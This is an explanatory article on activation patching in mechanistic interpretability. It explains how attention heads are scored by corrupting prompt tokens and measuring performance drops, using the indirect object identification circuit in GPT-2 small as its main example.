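# Scoring attention heads by corrupting input tokens and measuring the drop in performance

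## Attention heads, circuits and the origin of the method

Scoring attention heads by corrupting input tokens is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Attention heads are small units that work in parallel within each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The technique estimates how much each head contributes to a particular task. A researcher first changes a few key words of a prompt to remove the information the task needs. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, but feeds one head the internal values from the changed prompt, and records how far performance falls. Repeating this for every head produces a ranking.

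### What a head reads and writes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and then normalising them, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

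For what happens in between, later work on heads builds on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its position. Every layer then adds to it twice: first the attention heads add their outputs, then an MLP (a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately) adds its own. At the end a matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into logits. The final residual stream is therefore a plain sum:

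final vector = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

The method relies on this sum because each head contributes a separate term. A researcher can replace one term without changing the model's weights, then let the later layers compute on the altered total. The terms add up exactly in the residual stream, but their effects on the logits do not, because the model rescales the vector before each layer and again before the unembedding.

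Researchers use "reading" and "writing" as shorthand for what a head does to this vector. At position i, a head works as follows.

1. It computes a query vector from the residual stream at position i and a key vector from the stream at position i and at every earlier position. The match between the query and each key, after a softmax, gives a set of attention weights that sum to one.
2. It computes a value vector at each of those positions and averages the value vectors, using the attention weights.
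3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

The attention weights determine which positions a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over and in what form. The head's output can therefore change either because its attention has moved to other tokens or because the tokens it attends to now hold different information.

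In a transformer, only attention heads move information from one position to another. If the right continuation of a sentence depends on a name ten words back, at least one head must carry information about that name forward. This makes heads the natural components to study in any task where the answer already appears in the prompt.

### The running example: indirect object identification

The standard test case is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject, and the first and second mentions of his name are called S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random one-token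 names, using both possible orders of the two names in the opening clause.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The model does the task well. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the IO name exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

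A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out any that occurs twice and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a set of heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes. In the order in which information passes through them:

- Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about each token to the position just after it, so that the position after S1 holds a trace of "John".
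- Duplicate token heads (0.1 and 3.0, with a weaker 0.10) act at S2, attend back to S1 and write a signal that this name has occurred before.
- Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, with weaker 5.8 and 5.9) produce the same signal by another route, attending from S2 to the position after S1.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry the signal from S2 to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
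- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last position, attend mostly to the IO name and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads (eight heads in layers 9 to 11) take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are out of action.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences. When a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Induction heads do something slightly different in IOI, because the downstream computation depends on the position of the earlier "John" rather than the word that came after it.

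The 26 heads in the list form a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

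Two other tests supported the circuit without removing or replacing heads. To check that name movers copy names, the same researchers took the residual stream at a name's position early in the model, multiplied it by a name mover's matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name appeared among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also reasoned that if the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause mistakes. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small ranked the subject above the correct name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that mentioned the subject again had no such effect.

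The account is still incomplete. If the circuit contained everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model would do about the same damage. This held for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the gap between the two logit differences was as large as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The seven classes are the best-known reference point for testing head scores, but they come from measurements that can miss things.

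### Why a corrupted prompt cannot score a head by itself

Suppose a researcher changes S2 in the example, so that the sentence reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Neither "John" nor "Mary" is now the obvious answer, and the logit difference between them collapses. This shows that the model uses the second "John", but not what any particular head does. The new token changes the residual stream at its own position from the first layer on, and the heads spread the change to later positions. Many of the 144 heads now receive different inputs, and the researcher has only one number, the total drop, to divide among them.

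A head's output can differ between the two prompts without any later layer using the difference, so comparing outputs is not enough. Switching a head off while leaving the prompt unchanged measures everything the head contributes, including effects unrelated to the tokens in question. For instance, a head might make names in general more probable as the next word. Removing it would make "Mary" less probable, even though the head does not help distinguish Mary from John.

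We can attribute part of the drop to one head only if that head alone receives the corrupted information. This idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the ways a cause produces its effect. In the textbook example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the illness, so only part of the drug's effect on the illness comes through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this reasoning to language models, with the prompt in the role of the drug and a neuron or an attention head in the role of the aspirin.

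Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Put "man" in place of "nurse" and the ratio becomes 31.5 to 2.4, or 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change between the two:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

This figure describes the network as a whole. To measure the indirect effect through one component, Vig and colleagues kept the prompt about the nurse and set only that component to the value it would have had if the prompt had been about the man. Any resulting change in the ratio passed through that component, because the new word could affect the network only through it. Language models are unusually well suited to this kind of analysis because a researcher can run the same model on both prompts and combine the results at will, whereas a doctor cannot observe how the same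 patient would have fared without the drug.

### From pruning to patching

Researchers were ranking attention heads by importance before anyone corrupted prompts to do it. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested how many heads a trained model could do without, partly to make it faster. They multiplied one head's output by zero and compared the model's test-set score with that of the intact model. In an English-to-French translation model, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of those eight, removing the head improved the translations. When the researchers removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could delete about 20% of the heads in the translation model and about 40% in BERT, another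 early transformer, without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply beyond that, so a head that seems dispensable when removed alone may matter once other heads are gone.

These scores measure how much a head matters to translation in general, not what information it handles. Vig and colleagues came closer to identifying that information by measuring the effect of changing one word. They used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and passed the change to one head at a time in GPT-2 small. A few heads in the middle layers had the largest effects, and changing ten well-chosen heads together had as large an effect as changing all 144. The effects of changing single heads added up to nearly the effect of changing them together, which suggested that heads work more or less independently on this task. The intervention was narrower than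 the one in use today because it replaced a head's attention weights but not its value vectors. It could therefore detect a change in where the head's information came from, but would miss a change in the content.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, by measuring recovery instead of damage. In a method they called causal tracing, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually destroyed the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them.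 MLPs accounted for more of the recovery at that token than attention did, 6.6 points against 1.6 at their respective peaks. Causal tracing scored whole layers rather than individual heads.

The IOI study combined these ideas and applied them to single heads. Wang and colleagues paired each IOI sentence with a copy in which three unrelated random names replaced the originals. They then replaced a head's entire output with its output on the copy, so that both the attention pattern and the content came from the copy. They also restricted the substitution to chosen connections. By letting the new output reach the logits but no other head, they measured a head's direct effect. Only a few heads in the last layers stood out, the name movers and their negative counterparts. They next looked for the heads that shape the name movers' queries, and worked backwards in this way to the start of the circuit.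 When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated, which did not fit the earlier impression that heads are independent.

Researchers now apply such replacements to models with billions of parameters. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong only after reading a persuasive passage. They replaced the output of head 17.24 alone with its output from a matching prompt without the passage, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied misleading hints such as "I think the answer is B". When they reset eight heads together, 69% to 92% of the resulting wrong answers in three models were reversed, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. The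 strongest head in their Llama model was again 17.24.

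## The measurement, run by run

All these replacements are forms of activation patching, which overwrites an internal activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. Researchers call the original prompt the clean prompt and the version with changed tokens the corrupted prompt. Noising means putting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run.

### Noising, step by step

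This example scores head 9.9 using the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and a corrupted version with three unrelated names, "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of 9.9.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
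3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches 9.9, overwrite its output with the stored one, then let the run continue as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference and subtract it from the one in step 2. The result is the drop for this pair of prompts.
5. Repeat with many prompt pairs and average the drops. The average is the noising score of 9.9.
6. Do the same for every other head.

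The two answer tokens stay the same throughout, so step 4 still compares "Mary" with "John" even though neither name occurs in the corrupted prompt. A positive score means the head helps with the task. A negative score means corrupting the head improves performance, and researchers call it a negative head.

Everything the model computed before the patch keeps its clean value, and so do the other heads in layer 9, which work in parallel. Everything after the patch can change. The heads in layers 10 and 11 read a residual stream with one changed term, so they may attend to different tokens. The drop in performance includes all these later effects. *HydraHead* (2026), for example, blurs this point by describing all other components as remaining at their clean values and calling the result a component's direct effect. Holding the later heads at their clean values is a different experiment, called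 path patching, and can give a very different number.

### Where to apply the patch

In GPT-2 small, a head's average of value vectors has 64 numbers. The head's output matrix turns these into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. Software usually joins the averages of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which merges the heads' contributions into a single sum. Researchers therefore patch just before that multiplication. McCormick (2025) shows, by writing the product out in blocks, that each head's numbers are multiplied only by that head's part of the matrix, so swapping one head's 64 numbers changes only that head's term in the sum.

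*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) patches at this point, and so does `transformer_lens.patching`, a module of the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens. The module can also patch a head's queries, keys, values or attention weights separately, which helps to show whether the corruption changed where the head attends or what it copies. In newer models, several heads often share keys and values, so patching these can affect more than one head. Gemma 2-2B, for instance, has eight heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so overwriting one set would change two heads. TransformerLens avoids this by giving each head its own copy, as Wessel (2026) notes in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Patching outputs doesn't have this problem, because every head has its own output.

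A head writes an output at every token position, so the researcher must also decide at which positions to patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced a head's output at all positions at once to get one number per head. Kramár and colleagues treated each position separately, which takes longer but shows at which positions a head matters. The IOI circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

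A researcher who has a hypothesis can patch only the positions relevant to it. Wessel gave models examples of three-token patterns that followed either the ABA or the ABB rule, then asked for the last token of an incomplete pattern. She patched the third token of each example to find heads that encode the rule, and the final position of the prompt to find heads that apply it.

Copying activations position by position also requires the two prompts to line up token by token. If "Anna" were two tokens long and "John" one, every later activation would be copied to a position one off from where it belongs. So Wang and colleagues used only one-token names, and Wessel checked that every prompt had the expected number of tokens.

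### Counting the runs

A forward pass is one run of a prompt through the model. Each prompt pair takes 146 forward passes in GPT-2 small, with one on the corrupted prompt, one on the clean prompt and 144 patched passes. For 200 pairs, the total is 29,200. Scoring every position separately multiplies the number of patched passes by the prompt's length in tokens, so the 14-token example sentence takes 2,016 patched passes instead of 144.

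Some of those passes are unnecessary. Heads in these models attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so activations before the first changed token are identical in the two prompts. If the researcher changes only the second "John", the tenth token, patching any of the first nine positions gives a drop of exactly zero. Only the other five positions need patching, which takes 720 passes. Patching the first nine anyway can test the code, since any nonzero drop there indicates a bug.

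Larger models take more compute, but patching every head is still practical. Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 200 short prompt pairs take about 205,000 forward passes when each head is patched at a fixed set of positions. Wessel ran the Llama 3.1-8B experiments on a single graphics processor and the Gemma 2-2B experiments on a laptop.

Exact patching is less practical for smaller components such as neurons, because the compute required grows in proportion to both the number of components and the number of prompts, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At that scale, researchers first estimate the effects from gradients. Zhang and colleagues measure the error of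 such estimates against exact patching.

### The score as an indirect effect

The procedure has a compact definition in the language of causal mediation analysis. Write x for the clean prompt and x′ for the corrupted one. Let M(x) be the output of the chosen head on prompt x, and let Y(x, m) be the metric when the model runs on prompt x with that head's output set to m. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define a component's importance on one prompt pair as its natural indirect effect:

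natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

This is the patched result minus the clean one. The effect is "natural" because the head takes a value that it really has on some prompt, rather than an arbitrary value such as zero. Reversing the sign, so that damage counts as positive, and averaging over prompt pairs gives the noising score:

noising score = average of [Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))]

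Sign conventions vary, which matters when comparing published rankings. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute value of the average effect, which ranks a head that strongly helps beside one that strongly hurts. Their metric is a loss, so corrupting a helpful head raises it.

After averaging over prompts, a head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores zero, although it affects every prompt. Kramár and colleagues guard against this in their gradient estimates by taking absolute values before averaging.

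Sometimes, though, the cancellation is useful. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Some parts of the model may favour the more common animal name. If half the prompts ask which animal is smaller, that preference helps as often as it hurts and drops out of the average, while the effect of parts that hold facts about the animals remains. A head's noising score therefore depends on the set of prompt pairs used to measure it.

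### Denoising, the reverse experiment

Researchers can also copy in the other direction. In denoising, they store the head's output on the clean prompt, run the corrupted prompt with that one output restored, and measure how far performance recovers:

denoising score = average of [Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))]

Zhang and Nanda worked this way, and it is the default in TransformerLens. Noising is also called "resample ablation", and denoising is also called "causal tracing" or "knock-in". "Activation patching" can mean either.

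The two formulas differ only in the prompt that supplies the rest of the computation. If a head always added the same amount to the metric, whatever the rest of the model was doing, the two scores would be equal. They usually differ because they measure different things. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

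A head counts as necessary if performance falls when that head alone is corrupted and nothing else compensates. A head counts as sufficient if restoring it alone in the corrupted run recovers performance, given that the later layers still work and can turn its output into an answer. The gap between the two scores depends on whether heads rely on one another or can substitute for one another.

The difference arises partly because a restored activation contains the results of all the earlier steps. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI sentences by replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object, then restored the four S-inhibition heads, which recovered all of the lost logit difference. The duplicate token heads and induction heads that normally supply the S-inhibition heads were still corrupted, but the restored outputs already contained their signal. A researcher who looked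 only for activations that restore the behaviour could miss these earlier heads, even though the intact model relies on them.

Wessel's study also tests whether a small set of heads is sufficient to make the model follow a rule. Given two tokens and no examples, Gemma 2-2B completed the pattern according to the ABA rule only 1% of the time. Wessel then took the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a prompt with ten ABA examples and inserted them at the last position. The rate rose to 56%, so the 16 heads together were sufficient to bring in the rule on many prompts. When the outputs came from a prompt with ABB examples, the model gave the ABB answer to the same two tokens instead. Random heads from outside the circuit gave a rate below 1%. The nine heads that retrieve the answer token reached only 18% by themselves, which is too low to call them sufficient.

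### From a drop to a percentage

A drop of 1.4 in logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Researchers therefore report the drop as a percentage, but they do not all use the same denominator.

Here is an invented example. A model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the clean prompt and 2.1 after a patch, so the drop is 1.4. That is 40% of the clean score. The alternative is to divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, which is the effect of the changed tokens on the whole model. The result then depends on how the model does on the corrupted prompt:

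| Logit difference on the corrupted prompt | Gap | Drop as a share of the clean score | Drop as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| 0 | 3.5 | 40% | 40% |

Both rows are realistic. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" becomes about as negative as it was positive. With three unrelated names, the prompt favors neither answer, so the difference ends up near zero.

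The table keeps the drop fixed to show the arithmetic, but in a real experiment the drop would also change with the corruption. Suppose a head adds 1.4 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, adds nothing when the names are unrelated, and subtracts 1.4 when "John" and "Mary" trade roles. Noising the head with unrelated names lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.1, while noising it with the traded roles lowers it to 0.7. The drop doubles from 40% to 80% of the clean score but stays at 40% of the gap.

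Dividing by the gap therefore makes different corruptions easier to compare. Zhang and Nanda do this whenever they use the logit difference:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it recovered everything. For noising, the numerator becomes clean − patched. Values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave 1.04, and a negative head scores below zero.

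If the corrupted prompt reverses the answer, a logit difference of zero counts as 50% recovery, even though a patch could produce it by damaging the model until both names get equal logits. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can improve just because the wrong answer's logit fell, and they recommend looking at the two answers separately as well.

The denominator can also be so large that even a poor explanation of the model seems to account for nearly 100% of the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe this problem for experiments that measure loss, the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. A model that is confidently right on clean prompts will have an enormous loss when it runs on a corrupted prompt but is still scored on the original answer, which makes the denominator large. The researchers suggest using a baseline with a smaller loss, such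 as guessing uniformly among the possible answers.

The percentages for different heads need not add up to 100. In the IOI circuit, an S-inhibition head and a name mover handle the same information one after the other. Corrupting either head disrupts that information, so the same part of the drop can appear in both scores.

### Path patching

An ordinary noising score does not show how a head's effect reaches the output. Suppose corrupting head 8.6 lowers the logit difference. The head might write to the logits directly, or it might change what head 9.9 attends to. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish a component that acts only through a second one from a component that acts directly while the second one strengthens or weakens its signal.

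Path patching separates these cases. Wang and colleagues used it to restrict a head's corrupted output to chosen connections. It has a sender, the head under test, and a receiver, which can be the final logits or an input to another head. The procedure takes four runs.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the outputs of all heads.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output corrupted and every other head frozen at its clean output. Store the input that now arrives at the receiver.
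4. Run the clean prompt with only the receiver's input replaced by the stored one. Let everything after the receiver respond, and record the metric.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route that passes through one of them. The MLPs are not frozen, so an effect that reaches the receiver through an MLP still counts as direct. When the receiver is the logits, the third run already gives the result, because no heads or MLPs come after the logits.

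Wang and colleagues began with this case, corrupting the prompts with three random names. They tested the connection from each head to the logits and averaged the results over more than 200 prompt pairs. They needed to patch only the last position, because a head's output at an earlier position cannot reach the final prediction while the other heads are frozen. Corrupting any of the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) caused a large drop in the logit difference, while corrupting either negative name mover (10.7 or 11.10) caused a large rise.

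The S-inhibition heads do not stand out in this sweep, because they work through the name movers. They appeared only when Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver. Each further step back through the circuit used a new receiver:

| Receiver | Heads that lower the logit difference when corrupted along this path |
|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (10.7 and 11.10 raise it) |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
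| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 |

A low score in one row therefore does not make a head unimportant to the task. A component can also have a large direct effect but a small overall one, because later components counteract it. Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to overall effect for single neurons in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asked for the country of a city. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct connection to the output. For two neurons that gradient estimates had badly underestimated, the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2. A ratio of 12.2 means that the rest of the model cancelled more than nine tenths of the neuron's direct effect.

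Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from a single connection to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total, as the layers of a transformer do. Multiplying out the routes gives four places where the input x enters:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are the same prompt, this is equivalent to the original network. Using the corrupted prompt only for x₃ corrupts the path through both layers and leaves the other three paths clean.

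This lets researchers test an explanation as a whole, by corrupting every path except those they believe to be important and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried it on induction heads in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The textbook account implies that an induction head copies a token by reading its embedding directly, rather than through the first-layer heads. This explained 64.1% of the effect, on a scale where 0% is as bad as corrupting every path through the induction heads. When they also allowed first-layer heads to pass on information about that same token, the figure rose to 86.2%. Combined with similar claims about the queries and keys, however, the improved account explained only 48.6%.

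## Choosing which tokens to replace

A head's score can reflect only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the choice of which tokens to replace determines which heads the experiment can find. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian picks out the parts that represent its language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" picks out the parts that determine which fact about the landmark to retrieve. Patching does not find components that play the same role in both prompts. For example,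 changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal the components that detect that the answer must be a country.

### Important heads that score zero

A head that produces the same output on both prompts has a noising score of zero, even if later layers rely heavily on it, because patching in its corrupted-prompt output leaves the clean run unchanged.

An attention head's score can depend on which token is replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If a researcher replaces only "Peace" with a random word, the model fails because the neuron no longer receives the right combination. But if the head's attention has not shifted, it still copies "Nobel" to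 the same place, so it scores zero. Replacing only "Nobel" would give the head a high score. Running both versions shows which component depends on which word.

Attention patterns don't reliably show which heads will score zero. *Previous token heads* attend to the preceding token whatever the text. *APP* (2025), which describes a faster form of path patching, shows such a head with the same attention pattern on clean and corrupted IOI prompts. The head's output can still differ, because the token it copies from may have changed. Shortlisting only heads whose attention changes would therefore exclude it too early.

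The position of the changed token also matters. Activations before the first change are identical in the two prompts, which saves computation but means the method can miss heads that act there. In the IOI circuit, the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 act at the token after S1, the first "John". If the researcher changes only S2, the second "John", patching either head at that earlier position has no effect. Patching all positions at once helps little, because these heads' outputs differ only from S2 onwards, where they have no known role in the task. The researcher has to change the opening clause to find them.

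### What each IOI corruption traces

An IOI sentence contains information about which names are present, where each one appears and which one occurs twice. The correct answer has a value ("Mary") and a position (the second name in the sentence). Different corruptions change different parts of this information. The table below builds on one by Heimersheim and Nanda and lists the three names in order of appearance.

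| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | John, Mary, John | Mary | Nothing |
| Replace S2 with the IO name | John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name repeats; the answer's value and position |
| Replace S2 with a third name | John, Mary, Anna | Unclear | Whether any name repeats |
| Replace both names, keep the pattern | Anna, Tom, Anna | Tom | The names, but not their roles or positions |
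| Exchange the names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer's value, but not its position |
| Exchange the names in the opening clause | Mary, John, John | Mary | The answer's position, but not its value |
| Replace S1 and IO | Anna, Tom, John | Unclear | The names in the opening clause; whether any name repeats |
| Use three unrelated names | Anna, Tom, Paul | Unclear | All the names; whether any name repeats |

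Replacing S2 with the IO name is the smallest change that reverses the answer. The opening clause stays the same, so the experiment traces how the model uses the second mention to choose between the two names in that clause. But one name still occurs twice, so a head that signals only that some name has occurred before may have much the same output on both prompts.

Putting a third name at S2 removes the repetition, so the corrupted prompt mentions three people and no longer implies an answer. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models so that fewer components carry out a given behaviour, uses this replacement.

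Replacing both names while keeping the pattern has nearly the opposite effect. With the names "Anna, Tom, Anna", the prompt is still an ordinary IOI sentence, with the repeated name first and the answer second. Heads that pass on the position of the repeated name should barely change, while heads that carry the names should change a lot.

The two exchanges separate value from position. In their table, Heimersheim and Nanda describe one corruption as moving the names without changing who is subject and who is indirect object, but their example, "Mary, John, Mary", reverses the roles. The example fits what they say the corruption traces, which is the value of the indirect object with its position held constant.

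Patching can cause a drop even when the prompts differ only in the order of the names in the opening clause, although the right answer is "Mary" in both and the model should do equally well on each. Suppose the clean prompt has the names in the order "John, Mary, John", the corrupted prompt has "Mary, John, John", and an S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from the position of the repeated name. In the corrupted prompt, that is the second position. The second name in the clean prompt is "Mary", so inserting the corrupted signal there would steer the name movers away from the correct answer. The drop should be expressed as a share of the clean score, because the gap between the two unpatched scores is close to zero.

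Replacing the names in an IOI sentence with three unrelated names changes nearly everything that distinguishes it from other IOI sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies this corruption to six variants of the task, including passive sentences and sentences with filler. The corruption still preserves the grammar, so it doesn't reveal heads that only make a name likely as the next word, and researchers usually want to exclude those heads.

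### The same task, two lists of heads

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of tokens matters in GPT-2 small. In one experiment they replaced S2 with the IO name. In another they replaced S1 and IO with random names and left S2 alone. Each experiment used 500 sentences, and a head counted as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With the logit difference as the metric, they found these heads:

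| Tokens replaced | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Only three of the nine heads appear in both rows. Corrupting S2 found an induction head and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. Corrupting S1 and IO found all the name movers and their negative counterparts, but no other heads.

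The result held for more than one metric. Zhang and Nanda tried three metrics, each with replacement tokens and with random noise added to the tokens' embeddings. Corrupting S2 did not identify 9.6 or 10.0 in any of the six combinations. Corrupting S1 and IO identified all three name movers in five of the six. The exception was replacement tokens scored by probability, which identified only 9.9.

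One explanation is that each corruption traces different information. Replacing the second mention of the subject (S2) with the indirect object (IO) traces the value of the indirect object or its position, while changing the first mention of the subject (S1) and IO in place shows where the model processes the names.

A more specific reason may be that changing S1 and IO removes "Mary" from the prompt, which becomes "When Anna and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring an S-inhibition head can steer the name movers away from "John", but there is no "Mary" for them to copy. Restoring a name mover's output brings "Mary" in directly. When only S2 changes, both original names are still in the prompt, and restoring a single S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, so the effect of one name mover looks modest by comparison.

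These are all denoising scores, and noising with the same prompts would probably give a different list of heads. No name repeats in "Anna, Tom, John", so the S-inhibition heads' outputs on that prompt should lack the signal that steers the name movers away from "John". Inserting those outputs into the clean run would let the name movers attend to "John" again and lower the score. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by noising with three unrelated names, although they used path patching. So corrupting S1 and IO does not always hide the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn when a task has several that matter.

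### Building a usable prompt pair

The two prompts need equal token counts, which depend on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A dataset that works for one model can therefore fail on another, and it can fail even when the prompts align. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1645 to the year 16", which the model should complete with a later year. The prompts align in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, but GPT-2 small gets 100% right and Llama-3-8B gets 0%, which leaves no drop in performance to measure. Llama's tokenizer splits a year into three digits and one digit, so a two-digit token followed by another two-digit token presumably never appeared in its training data, and the model produces whitespace instead.

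Equal length is also not enough when the change moves information to different positions. Wong and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and swapped either the letters of two options or their texts. They patched the residual stream rather than heads, at the line break after each option. When the texts are swapped, the state after "white" can be patched into the option that now says "white" or into the option with the same letter. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, matching by text restored 70% of the correct answer's lost logit and matching by letter restored 18%. In Qwen3-8B, matching by text restored 71% and matching by letter 91%. A researcher who tried only one alignment could have drawn opposite conclusions about the two models.

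A corrupted prompt should also be something the model could plausibly encounter. Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", both 11 tokens long. Each prompt has a true completion, so either one can serve as the clean prompt, and the other's completion is a known wrong answer. If the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, the logit difference compares "Paris" with "Kyoto", and the corrupted prompt pushes the model towards "Kyoto" instead of merely confusing it.

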